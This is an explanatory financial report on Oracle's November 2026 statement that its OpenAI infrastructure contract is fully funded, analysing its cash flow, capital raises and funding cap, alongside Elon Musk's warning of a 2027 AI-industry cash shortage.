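# Oracle's defense of its AI data-center financing and Elon Musk's cash-shortage warning, November 2026

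## Oracle, its OpenAI contract and how the data centers are paid for

On 20 November 2026, the American software and cloud company Oracle said that it had secured all the money it needs to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. The next day Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, warned on the social network X that the AI industry would run short of cash in 2027, because companies pay for computers months before the computers bring in any revenue. Neither statement was a response to the other, though people have widely read them together. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) is time-stamped 22:28 UTC on 20 November. *Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk posted on the 21st in reply to the AI researcher François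 Chollet.

### From databases to AI computing

Oracle was founded in 1977 and made its name in database management, according to cafetechinenglish's *Oracle's revenge*. Companies use database software to store and search their records. Selling it takes little capital because, once the program exists, another license costs almost nothing to supply. Customers also pay for support year after year.

In its cloud business, Oracle keeps computers in data centers, and customers pay to use them over the internet or to use Oracle's own business applications running on them. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows that cloud services brought in 51% of revenue in the year to May 2026, up from 37% two years earlier. Over the same two years, applications fell from 65% of cloud revenue to 47%, so renting out computing power now brings in more than half.

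AI accounts for much of that growth. Companies that train and run AI models need huge numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), and many would rather rent them than build their own data centers. Between June and August 2026, Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $7.4 billion, while its software revenue fell by 3%. Over the same three months, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity to customers, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's article about Oracle's September earnings call for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. Oracle now counts itself among the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

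### The contract with OpenAI

In a June 2025 regulatory filing, Oracle disclosed a cloud deal worth $30 billion a year without naming the customer. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the partnership but not the amount, according to investingLive's *OpenAI confirmed as Oracle’s US$30bn cloud client, fueling stock surge* (2025). That month the two companies also agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. In September, OpenAI (2025) valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over the following five years.

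The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the agreement, reported that the five-year contract begins in 2027 and covers roughly as much power as four million American households consume. The Decoder summarized the report in *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. TechSpot calculated an average of $60 billion a year, at a time when OpenAI's annual revenue was about $10 billion.

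These accounts differ on when the contract ends and how much OpenAI pays each year. Five years from OpenAI's announcement end in 2030, while five years from 2027 end around 2032. The filing's $30 billion a year is half of the $60 billion average. A gradual build-up could explain part of the difference, since Oracle hands over large sites building by building and OpenAI would pay little at first and far more later. The accounts are consistent on when the large payments begin. Oracle's 2025 filing said the revenue would start in its fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027.

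Oracle already supplies OpenAI with computers at a campus in Abilene, Texas, and the 4.5 gigawatts are in addition to that campus. Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips there in June 2025. By September 2026, it had reportedly handed over six of the campus's eight buildings, and OpenAI had reportedly trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. OpenAI named sites for the additional capacity in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, then one in Wisconsin, along with a possible 600-megawatt extension near Abilene. Together these could supply over 5.5 gigawatts, somewhat more than the agreement's maximum. Oracle has since added a campus in Michigan.

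### Who pays for what

A data center of this kind has several owners of different parts, and the money for each part comes from a different place.

A developer usually owns the data center, finds the land, arranges the power supply and borrows most of the cost of construction. Banks will lend that much only if they can see who will pay the rent, so Oracle signs a lease commitment, a promise to rent the finished building for years, before it is built. In New Mexico, that promise helped the developers obtain about $18 billion in loans from some 20 banks in 2025, according to Peck's *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (2026). Oracle did not borrow that money, but the lenders were relying on its rent. By the end of August 2026, Oracle had signed $288 billion of leases that had yet to take effect, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid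 Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

Oracle then fills the building with GPUs, servers and networking equipment, and runs them. This is the part for which Oracle itself needs large sums. It can use its earnings, borrow, or sell new shares. It can also use vendor financing, in which suppliers let it lease equipment or pay for it later.

OpenAI pays Oracle to use the computers. Oracle has to cover the rent, running costs and equipment from those payments and still make a profit. The developer uses Oracle's rent to repay its banks. This chain of payments starts only once the computers work.

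Under some contracts, the customer either prepays Oracle, which spends the money on chips, or buys the chips itself and has Oracle install them, an arrangement known as customer-provided hardware. In June 2026 Oracle said that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts was worth $75 billion, and that these arrangements substantially reduced the capital it has to raise. Because that figure combines the large AI contracts, it doesn't show how much of the equipment for OpenAI was paid for by someone other than Oracle.

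### Reading Oracle's cash figures

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which at Oracle now means mostly chips, servers and networking equipment. It excludes much of the sites' cost because developers construct most of the buildings and Oracle pays for them later through rent. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company must cover the gap with savings, borrowing or share sales.

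In its earnings release of 10 September 2026, Oracle (2026) reported capital expenditure of $28.5 billion for June to August and operating cash flow of $23.1 billion. Free cash flow was therefore minus $5.4 billion. The release also gives the four quarters before that (all amounts in billions of dollars, rounded):

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | of which large customer prepayments | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
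|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| September–November 2025 | 2.1 | 0 | 12.0 | −10.0 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 7.2 | 0 | 18.6 | −11.5 |
| March–May 2026 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 |
| June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 28.5 | −5.4 |

The gap appears to have narrowed since the winter, even as spending rose, but prepayments explain much of that. Without the $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance, free cash flow in the latest quarter would have been minus $16.8 billion, the lowest of the five quarters. That figure somewhat understates Oracle's position, because it excludes the prepayments but still counts the equipment they paid for, which Oracle would otherwise have had to finance. Oracle adjusts for this in its own measure, the "net cash outlay" for capital expenditure, which was $18.0 billion for the quarter. But Oracle owes customers computing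 time in return for the prepayments, and when it delivers that time it will book revenue without receiving the cash again. Accountants treat prepayments made this far ahead as partly a loan from the customer.

Oracle made a profit throughout. Its net income for June to August 2026 was $4.8 billion, up 63% on a year earlier. Profit differs from cash flow because a company spreads the cost of a server over its expected life, as depreciation, even though it pays for the server sooner. Oracle's depreciation for the quarter was $3.2 billion, about a ninth of what it spent on new assets in the same period. A company growing this fast can report record earnings and still need outside money to pay its suppliers.

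Oracle's cash, including restricted cash, rose by $7.6 billion over the quarter only because it sold $20 billion of new shares. Without the sale, its cash would have fallen by more than $12 billion. On the September call, 龙 reported, Oracle's management forecast capital expenditure of $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, with a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion. It expects revenue of at least $90 billion over the same year, so Oracle plans to spend roughly as much on equipment as it takes in from customers.

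The case for doing so rests on Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, which it calls "remaining performance obligations". At the end of August 2026 the backlog stood at $664 billion, nearly ten times Oracle's revenue for the previous fiscal year. The OpenAI deal is the main reason it is so large. In September 2025 Oracle announced that the backlog had jumped 359% in a year, to $455 billion, and the Wall Street Journal traced most of that quarter's new contracts to OpenAI. Bank of America's analysts estimated in June 2026 that OpenAI still accounted for more than half of the backlog, according to crypto.news (2026).

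The backlog becomes revenue only as Oracle delivers the computing power, which requires the building, electricity and equipment to be in place, so Oracle cannot use the backlog to buy the chips. Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts in September that she expected about half of the backlog to become revenue within 36 months.

Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May and is named for the year in which it ends, so the quarter from June to August 2026 is the first of fiscal 2027, and fiscal 2028 runs from June 2027 to May 2028. In its November statement, Oracle forecast positive free cash flow for the second half of fiscal 2028, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028. Almost all of calendar 2027, the year Musk warned about, falls before that period.

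### Funding rounds before October 2026

By October 2026 Oracle had been raising money for the build-out for more than a year. In September 2025 it sold $18 billion of bonds. GuruFocus also reported talks on another $38 billion to build data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. At that point Oracle expected capital expenditure of $35 billion in fiscal 2026. The developers, not Oracle, took on the separate $18 billion of bank loans for New Mexico.

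In December 2025 attention turned to the developers' financing. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that had backed other Oracle data centers, was not among the backers of the Michigan campus. Its absence did not increase Oracle's own debts, but it reminded investors that Oracle can't install computers in a building until the developer has the funding to build it. By June 2026 the campus's developer, Related Digital, and the investment firm Blackstone had secured funding for the site, at a cost that crypto.news put at $16 billion.

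At the start of February 2026, Oracle announced a much larger plan to raise $45–50 billion during the calendar year from shares and debt, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. It said it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026 beyond that transaction, so investors who disliked the debt could at least see a limit to it. Within days, Oracle had raised about $30 billion. But the sale it completed in November 2026 included bonds as well as shares.

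Doubts about OpenAI's funding also hurt the reception of the February announcement. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and Oracle responded with a post on X saying that the Nvidia deal had "zero impact" on its financial relationship with OpenAI. Oracle meant to reassure investors, but the post reminded them how much of its future revenue depended on OpenAI's ability to raise money. Fortune (2026) blamed the post for wiping out the goodwill that the funding plan had earned. Oracle's shares closed 2.5% lower that day.

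Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centers in fiscal 2026, nearly 60% more than it had expected in September 2025 and $5.7 billion above its later guidance. Its free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* that Oracle set out plans in June 2026 to raise another $40 billion. Oracle sold the $20 billion of shares gradually over the summer, on the stock exchange at market prices. In October it capped further sales of shares and debt, and in November it carried out what it called its final sale.

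## Oracle's case that it is fully funded

### The plan of 28 October

Oracle set out the plan behind its November statement at an investor day on 28 October 2026. It had sold $20 billion of shares over the summer and promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through May 2030, half from shares and half from debt. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reported that Oracle expected free cash flow to turn positive late in fiscal 2028 and reach $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected it to still be negative. From then on, Oracle expected to pay for its growth out of its own cash.

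The cap didn't reduce what Oracle planned to raise in the current year. In June, according to The Star's *Oracle’s AI spending for 2026 exceeds forecast* (2026), Oracle had said it would raise nearly $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of shares. That left almost $20 billion, which is about what the cap allowed. The new part of the October plan was a promise to raise nothing more in the following three years. This was a large promise because Oracle had, by Stan's account, raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026 alone.

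Oracle believes it is fully funded because it expects its spending to fall while its revenue keeps rising. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told investors that cash flow would turn positive after two years of peak spending on data centers, and Dunya News' *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028* (2026) also tied the targets to a decline in capital spending. Maxson said Oracle would add seven gigawatts of capacity in the next couple of years, taking its total past 10 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028, in May 2028. Oracle would have to add a little over one gigawatt a quarter for a year and a half, somewhat faster than the 850 megawatts it delivered to AI customers between June and August.

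In its investor-day release, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, or growth of more than 35% a year from fiscal 2026. It also forecast an operating margin of at least 40%, or about $90 billion of operating profit, excluding expenses such as shares granted to employees.

Customers have already signed contracts for most of the revenue Oracle expects before the target year. If revenue grows at a steady rate from the $90 billion Oracle expects this fiscal year to $225 billion in fiscal 2030, it will total about $380 billion for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Maxson expects half of the $664 billion backlog, or about $330 billion, to become revenue within 36 months, nearly the same period. As long as its customers can pay, Oracle mostly has to deliver what it has sold rather than find new buyers.

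Oracle also has an older business that doesn't depend on any AI campus opening on time. It earned $19.8 billion from software support in fiscal 2026, up from $19.5 billion the year before, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* in the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, which likens this income to an annuity. Oracle's operations as a whole generated $32.0 billion of cash that year. That was well short of the $55.7 billion it spent on long-lived assets, but a company that only rented out AI chips would not have that money.

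### What the cap leaves out

The cap applies only to new sales of shares and debt, not to refinancing, which is borrowing to repay older debts. Oracle's total borrowings were $129.5 billion at the end of May 2026, up from $92.6 billion a year earlier, according to capefearadvisors. Oracle can therefore maintain that level of debt until 2030 without using any of the cap. But every $10 billion it refinances at a rate one percentage point higher would add $100 million a year in interest.

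The cap also excludes vendor financing, customer-provided hardware and customer prepayments. Oracle said it expected all three to reduce its upfront cash needs until free cash flow turns positive. Vendor financing is the closest of these to ordinary borrowing because Oracle still owes the bill. Oracle could owe suppliers more without exceeding the cap, which covers only money raised from investors, such as through bonds.

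Oracle had been working toward this for months. In March 2026 its finance chief at the time, Doug Kehring, told analysts that the most interesting development was the "uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle" (Fortune, 2026), meaning that Oracle's data centers could keep growing while customers paid for more of the equipment. In June Oracle said it would have to find about $70 billion for capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, not counting $20–25 billion of customer prepayments and timing effects (Wheatley, 2026). Its September forecast was consistent with this. On those figures, Oracle doesn't have to find the money for roughly a quarter of its planned spending this year.

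Rent is also outside the cap, and Oracle has signed $288 billion of leases that have not yet started. Oracle argues that rent shouldn't require any fundraising. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told analysts in December 2025 that Oracle incurs no expenses for its large data centers until they are operational, according to The Stack. If the rent on a building begins only when customers can use it, their payments can cover the rent. The argument is weaker for the equipment inside the buildings, much of which Oracle has to buy before it can charge customers for it.

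### The November sale

On 2 November, five days after the investor day, Oracle launched a sale that used up the cap. It sold 86,206,897 shares at $116 each, for a total of $10 billion. It also sold $10 billion of notes, a type of bond, which mature between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7.000% to 8.650% annual interest.

Oracle will pay between $700 million and $865 million a year in interest on the notes, the amounts it would owe if all of them carried the lowest or the highest rate. That interest will fall as Oracle repays the earliest notes, unless it borrows again to repay them. Oracle can afford this, since its net income for June to August alone was more than five times the upper figure. Under US accounting rules, companies deduct interest before arriving at operating cash flow, so Oracle's free cash flow targets should already allow for it. Even $865 million is less than 3% of the $30 billion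 in free cash flow that Oracle is aiming for in fiscal 2029.

Oracle pays no interest on the shares, but selling them reduces each existing shareholder's stake in the company. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 2,880,471,000 shares outstanding on 12 June 2026. The November sale added 3.0% to that number, so an investor who had owned 1% of Oracle would now own about 0.97%. The June count may not include all the shares Oracle sold over the summer, but even if Oracle sold the entire $20 billion after that date, at an average price of only $116, the November shares would still have added 2.8%.

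If Oracle had raised all $20 billion by selling shares at the same price, it would have added about 6% to its share count and paid no interest. If it had raised everything from notes at the same rates, it would have owed $1.4–1.7 billion of interest a year and had twice as much to repay. By selling both, Oracle diluted its shareholders less than an all-share sale would have, but it must use some of its future cash flow to pay interest and repay the notes.

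So far this fiscal year, however, Oracle has relied more on selling shares. Debt made up about 90% of the money it raised in fiscal 2026, but $30 billion of the $40 billion it has raised in fiscal 2027 came from shares. Oracle never has to repay money raised this way, so the shift helps protect its credit rating, which S&P cut in July to one notch above junk.

### The statement of 20 November

Oracle posted its statement on X at 4:01pm New York time on a Friday, a minute after the US stock market closed, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). The statement is three short paragraphs long.

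Oracle opens with the claim that it "has secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". The next sentence makes a broader claim, that with its "final capital raise" Oracle became "the first hyperscaler fully funded for this investment cycle". An investment cycle covers everything Oracle is building, for OpenAI and for everyone else. If money ran short, Oracle could put OpenAI's sites first and delay other work, and the claim about OpenAI would still be true while the broader one would not.

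Oracle then says that the financing it outlined at the investor day, including vendor financing, "is in place". This is the most important new information in the statement, because in October Oracle had described what it expected vendor financing to do. EconoTimes reported the same day that the vendor financing was in place, although the line under its headline still called it "planned". A supplier that has signed a credit agreement must normally provide the credit if Oracle meets the conditions, but one that has only discussed credit can still refuse it. "In place" suggests signed agreements, but Oracle doesn't say how many it has or what conditions they carry.

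Oracle's legal exposure is a reason to take the phrase seriously. The version on its website carries a standard notice warning that Oracle's plans and expectations are subject to material risks. US securities law gives companies some protection when forecasts with such a warning turn out to be wrong, but that protection doesn't cover false statements about the present. "Has secured" and "is in place" are about the present, so Oracle would be taking a serious risk if it used those words about money that nobody had agreed to provide. Its forecasts deserve less confidence because they depend on events that have yet to happen. Oracle left those forecasts as they were in October, with free cash flow turning positive between December 2027 and May 2028 and passing $30 billion the following fiscal year.

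The statement also reports progress at the Abilene and Shackelford campuses, where Oracle says the next handover of Nvidia equipment is on schedule.

### The reports that Oracle denied in advance

Oracle's statement denies news stories that had apparently not yet been published, saying that any media reports "that will come out and say the contrary are incorrect and wrong". Companies rarely deny a story in public before it appears. Dina noted that Oracle did not say which reports it had in mind.

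The best clue to the denial's future tense and timing is in the two sentences just before it. Oracle says that any further private discussions with vendors are "just additional options" and that its ability to deliver on the OpenAI contract doesn't depend on them. Oracle didn't need to mention private discussions to say that the contract was funded. It may have expected a story that it was asking suppliers for more credit, perhaps because a reporter had asked it for comment, as reporters usually do before they publish. That would explain both the tense and the timing, but this is a guess.

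The denial is also narrower than it first sounds. Oracle's statement allows for talks with suppliers about credit without confirming them, so only a report that Oracle needed those talks to succeed would contradict it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Oracle did, since the meetings might look the same either way.

A company with enough money could still have good reasons to hold such talks. Oracle had just agreed to pay 7% or more on its new notes, and a supplier eager to sell equipment might offer cheaper credit. More credit would also give Oracle a reserve in case costs rose, though wanting one suggests that the existing plan may not include a large reserve.

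### What "fully funded" can mean

When Oracle says it is fully funded, it must mean that all its expected sources of money will cover all its expected costs until its operations can pay for themselves. It can't mean that the money is already in the bank, as the phrase ordinarily would. Oracle expects to spend up to $70 billion of its own money on capital expenditure in fiscal 2027 alone, and it has raised $40 billion from investors this fiscal year. Most of the rest has to come from customers' payments, many of which Oracle hasn't yet received.

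Oracle's published figures allow a rough check on that claim. Excluding large prepayments, its operations brought in $11.7 billion of cash between June and August 2026. Four quarters like that would make about $47 billion. But summer is a strong season for Oracle, and in fiscal 2026 it supplied almost 30% of the year's operating cash flow on the same basis. If that share holds this year, the total will be about $40 billion. The table compares both estimates with the $70 billion, then shows the result if Oracle keeps using up cash at the same rate from June to November 2027, the last six months before it expects free cash flow to turn positive.

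| Billions of dollars, rounded | If every quarter matches June–August | If the year follows last year's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow in fiscal 2027, without large prepayments | 47 | 40 |
| Oracle's own outlay on capital expenditure, at most | 70 | 70 |
| Gap in fiscal 2027 | 23 | 30 |
| Gap in June–November 2027, at the same rate | 12 | 15 |
| Total gap | 35 | 45 |
| Shares and notes sold in fiscal 2027 | 40 | 40 |

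Oracle's claim is believable, because the $40 billion it raised is in the middle of the range that these estimates suggest it needs. But that leaves little to spare. Oracle would have $5 billion left over at the low end of the range and be $5 billion short at the high end.

The table leaves out several things that could help Oracle. Oracle had some cash at the start of the year. Its operating cash flow should grow as more computers start running, and in September it forecast that revenue for the quarter to November would be 30% to 34% higher than a year earlier. Vendor financing could also cover a shortfall, although the "timing effects" that Oracle excludes from the $70 billion may already include equipment it has received but not yet paid for. However, Oracle also needs money for dividends and the repayment of old debts, which free cash flow doesn't count. Its spending in the second half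 of 2027 could also exceed this year's rate, because its two peak years will not be over by then.

The check also shows that Oracle's claim to be "fully funded" rests partly on forecasts. Oracle has the $40 billion from investors, before fees. It has yet to earn most of the $40–47 billion from its operations, and will do so only if it delivers computing power on time to customers who pay. A bank lending to a single power station would be cautious about counting such income until the station was running. Oracle has a better claim to count it because it already earns large sums from software and working data centers.

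### The first hyperscaler?

Oracle's claim to be the *first* hyperscaler in this position is harder to accept, because its largest rivals pay for most of their data centers with cash they earn. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, states without qualification that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta pay out of operating cash. The Stack, writing about Oracle's December 2025 results, was more careful, saying that the hyperscalers' spending had come "largely" from their own cash while Oracle had turned to debt. Either way, a company that can pay its bills from its income was funded before Oracle was, and never depended on a final sale to get there.

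Oracle's claim to be first makes sense only in a narrow sense. It may be the first hyperscaler to say how much outside money its expansion needs, raise all of it and promise to raise no more. That helps shareholders estimate how many new shares to expect. Rivals that borrow by choice have had little reason to make such a promise.

Oracle's funding looks more like that of CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds", smaller and newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operations brought in, according to the newsletter Global Data Center Hub, which concluded that customers had become a key lender to the company. Oracle's customers paid it $11.4 billion in advance between June and August, about half of its operating cash flow for the quarter. Oracle is far larger and more profitable than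 CoreWeave and has a software business that CoreWeave lacks, but the way it pays for growth is somewhere between CoreWeave's and Microsoft's.

### Using the whole cap in five days

Oracle announced a limit meant to last until May 2030 and reached it almost at once. One interpretation is that Oracle was completing its planned fundraising. It had said in June that it would raise about this much during the fiscal year, so the November sale was not a response to a sudden emergency. A company confident in its plan would also have had good reasons to sell early. Doing so removed the risk that interest rates would rise or Oracle's share price would fall before it got the money, and investors no longer had to wonder when the next sale would come.

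Another view is that Oracle has left itself no room for higher costs. The cap expires in about three and a half years, and Oracle expects to keep spending more cash than it takes in for the first of those years. If costs rise during that time, it can't sell more shares or bonds without breaking its promise. Its record gives some reason for concern, since the overrun in fiscal 2026 alone, almost $21 billion above Oracle's September 2025 forecast, was larger than the whole cap. Not all of the overrun was bad news, because a company that builds faster can also start charging its customers sooner, but Oracle had to find the cash first.

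Nothing suggests that the cap is legally binding, however, and Oracle has changed its fundraising plans before. In February 2026 it called that month's bond sale a "single, one-time issuance", but it sold more notes in November. The February wording was an expectation rather than a guarantee, and Oracle's spending plans had grown in the meantime. Still, the second sale gives investors a reason to be careful with the word "final".

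This history is more worrying for shareholders than for OpenAI. If the plan falls short, Oracle will probably break its promise and sell more shares or bonds, provided it can find buyers, rather than leave data centers unfinished. The cap is therefore unlikely to stop Oracle from delivering, but it gives shareholders only limited protection against further dilution.

### What the statement leaves out

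Oracle doesn't say in the statement how much vendor financing it has. The better and worse estimates in the rough check above differ by $10 billion. If suppliers have agreed to provide at least that much on top of what Oracle already counts, the plan has a reasonable margin even in the worse case, but $2 billion wouldn't be enough. Disclosing the amount would have settled the question, but Oracle may have had commercial reasons not to, since a supplier that knows what its competitors have offered can bargain harder.

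Oracle also does not name the vendors or say when it must pay them. If the payments fall due before December 2027, vendor financing will only delay them until later in the same shortage. If they fall due in fiscal 2029 or later, Oracle can pay them from the surplus it expects by then, although this would leave less for growth.

The statement also omits how much Oracle still expects from customer prepayments and what it has to do to receive them. Customers might pay on fixed dates, in which case a late building would leave Oracle's cash largely unaffected for a time. They might instead pay only as Oracle reaches certain stages of construction, so a late building would also delay the cash.

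Oracle also gives no end date for "this investment cycle". Going by its October plan, the cycle ends when free cash flow turns positive, between December 2027 and May 2028. But Oracle is still selling computing power. If it signs another contract as large as OpenAI's before then, it will need more equipment than it has planned for. Under the cap, the customer or the suppliers would have to provide most of the money. Oracle could also turn the contract down or declare a new cycle.

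## Musk's warning of a cash shortage in 2027

Musk's warning was a reply to a post by François Chollet, who created Keras, an open-source tool for building neural networks. At the end of a week in which US share prices fell sharply, Chollet had argued that AI stocks were undervalued. Musk didn't dispute that demand for computing power was strong. He wrote that companies would struggle to get their new computers running, and that the industry would run short of cash while it waited for them to earn anything.

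### Chollet's case for AI demand

Chollet said that either investors believed the AI build-out was over and demand for computing had peaked, or this was a rare chance to buy, according to China News Jingwei's *马斯克最新警告* (2026).

Most of Chollet's evidence concerned shortages. The spot price of GPUs, the price for buying at short notice, was still rising. Manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary working memory (DRAM) they could make through 2029, and Chollet expected chips and memory to stay scarce into the 2030s. He also said the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every five months, or more than fivefold a year. He put the profit margin on inference, running a trained model to answer users, at 70–85%. Faisal attributes the margin figure to Musk, but China News Jingwei's fuller account of the exchange shows it was Chollet's.

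The shortages are a good reason to doubt that demand is about to collapse. If customers were losing interest, they would be giving up rented computers, and GPU prices would probably be falling.

Investors can learn less from the margin, because a company can make a large profit on each answer and still lose money after paying to train its next model. The company may also not own the data center, in which case its margin is separate from the owner's. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, reported that data-center owners need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover their financing costs and capital spending, but that AI revenue linked to those data centers is forecast to be only $3.6 trillion. Even if customers want all the computing power they can get, they may not pay enough to cover its cost.

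### Musk's argument

Musk accepted that customers wanted more computing power than they could get. To meet that demand, a company pays for chips, then has to power them, cool them and get them working reliably before customers will pay to use them. Musk called this work "incredibly hard". If it takes a few months longer than planned, the company needs extra money to cover the delay. Musk concluded that such delays across the industry would together require "hundreds of billions of incremental dollars just for working capital".

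Working capital is the cash a business needs between paying its costs and receiving its revenue. A shop that pays for coats in July and sells them in October needs enough cash to last three months. Accountants don't normally use the term for chips, which they treat as long-lived assets, but Musk was describing the same delay between payment and revenue.

There is good evidence that data centers are running late. In October, TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies* cited an April report that shortages of power and electrical equipment could delay or cancel 30–50% of the US AI data centers planned for 2026. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) described AI hardware sitting in warehouses waiting for electricity. Builders also have to speed up, because S&P Global expects data centers in the US and Canada to add about 20 gigawatts of power capacity in 2027, up from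 about 8 gigawatts in 2026, according to Faisal. These sources don't give an average delay for the industry, so "a few months" is Musk's own estimate, though a believable one.

Chollet's evidence suggests that a company whose building is late would take a risk by delaying its chip purchases too. When suppliers have sold their memory years ahead, a buyer who postpones an order may lose its place in the queue. Strong demand therefore worsens the problem Musk describes, because it pushes companies to pay for equipment before they have anywhere to run it.

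### How large the gap could be

Musk did not explain how he arrived at hundreds of billions. Multiplying the industry's average monthly spending by the number of months lost is a simple way to test the figure.

Estimates of annual spending vary because they count different things. The market research firm IDC forecasts worldwide AI infrastructure spending of $521 billion in 2026, according to Cailian Press's *算力疯狂扩产埋隐患？* (2026). Sterling reported that four of the largest US technology companies alone plan to spend $720–740 billion, most of it on data centers and chips. Faisal, citing Goldman Sachs, put AI capital expenditure for the year at nearly $1 trillion. The table uses the middle of Sterling's range and rounds Goldman's figure up.

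| 2026 spending, billions of dollars | Per month | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 (IDC) | 43 | 130 | 261 |
| 730 (four US companies) | 61 | 183 | 365 |
| 1,000 (Goldman Sachs) | 83 | 250 | 500 |

Four of the six results are above $200 billion, so Musk's figure is the right order of magnitude on this test. The calculation assumes that companies spend evenly through the year, pay in full before the delay begins and keep buying at the same pace during it. It also assumes that every project is late. If only half of the equipment were late, the results would halve. But Musk predicted the shortage for 2027, when spending may be higher. IDC found that spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 53% higher than a year earlier. If spending in 2027 were 50% higher than in 2026, the results would also be 50% higher.

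A more serious problem with the test is that it measures the value of the equipment that would sit idle, which companies had already planned to pay for. In a delay, they lose the income they expected from that equipment. Suppose that a data center's equipment earns back its cost in four years. Equipment worth $1 trillion would then bring in $250 billion a year after running costs. A three-month delay would leave its owners about $63 billion short, and a six-month delay $125 billion short. By this measure, Musk's figure looks too high unless the delays are long or spending grows a lot.

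The larger figures make sense if the industry depends on using the same money repeatedly. A bank may make a construction loan that it expects the borrower to replace with a longer-term one once the site is running. If the site is late, the bank can't lend that money to the next project, and the industry would have to find it elsewhere to keep building on schedule. If companies financed everything this way, the extra money needed would equal the full value of the idle equipment.

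Companies pay for some of their equipment with their own cash or with long-term debt, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Musk's figure is possible, but a delay of just a few months would produce it only if most projects were late and most builders relied on short-term money.

### Where the money could come from

Musk ended his post by asking where the money would come from. The largest technology companies could provide some of it, but they have less to spare than before. Even Meta reported negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion in October, according to Osmonbekov.

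Companies around the world have already issued nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, by Goldman's count. Another $250 billion would increase that total by more than 40%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told CNBC in October that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure because the industry was competing with governments for loans.

Suppliers could also wait longer to be paid, and customers could pay earlier, as some of Oracle's customers already do. Either would leave the company building the data center with more cash and the supplier or customer with less, so it would help the industry as a whole only if the supplier or customer had money to spare.

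Companies could also buy less. If they can't afford to own idle chips, they will postpone orders despite the risk of losing their place, and the industry will need less money. The shortage would then lead to slower construction and weaker chip sales, with fewer bankruptcies than Musk's language might suggest. That could still hurt investors who took Chollet's advice. The post that Musk answered showed chipmakers' shares trading at low prices relative to their expected profits, according to Zhitong Finance's *马斯克再发警告* (2026). Those profits depend on customers continuing to buy.

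### Musk's forecasts in August and October

Musk had been making parts of this argument for months. On 29 August he wrote that, by a "consensus estimate", about 15 gigawatts of the AI computing hardware produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) took him to mean that the bottleneck was electrical and cooling equipment rather than electricity. Musk put it slightly differently, writing that the task was harder than just finding power because builders also needed transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, very large chillers and complex networks. A site with power could therefore still be months from opening.

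Fifteen gigawatts is three-quarters of the capacity that S&P expects US and Canadian data centers to add in 2027. Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion in the quarter when it delivered 850 megawatts to AI customers, or about $34 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 15 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. This is a crude estimate, since some of Oracle's spending was for sites that had yet to open and some customers bought their own chips. Not all 15 gigawatts would be late, because chips that leave the factory in December 2027 would still be waiting for installation at the end of the year even if every project went to plan.

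On 25 October, Musk wrote in a reply to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that over the previous few weeks debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. TechSpot reported that Palihapitiya expected unused computing capacity to become a problem in 2027.

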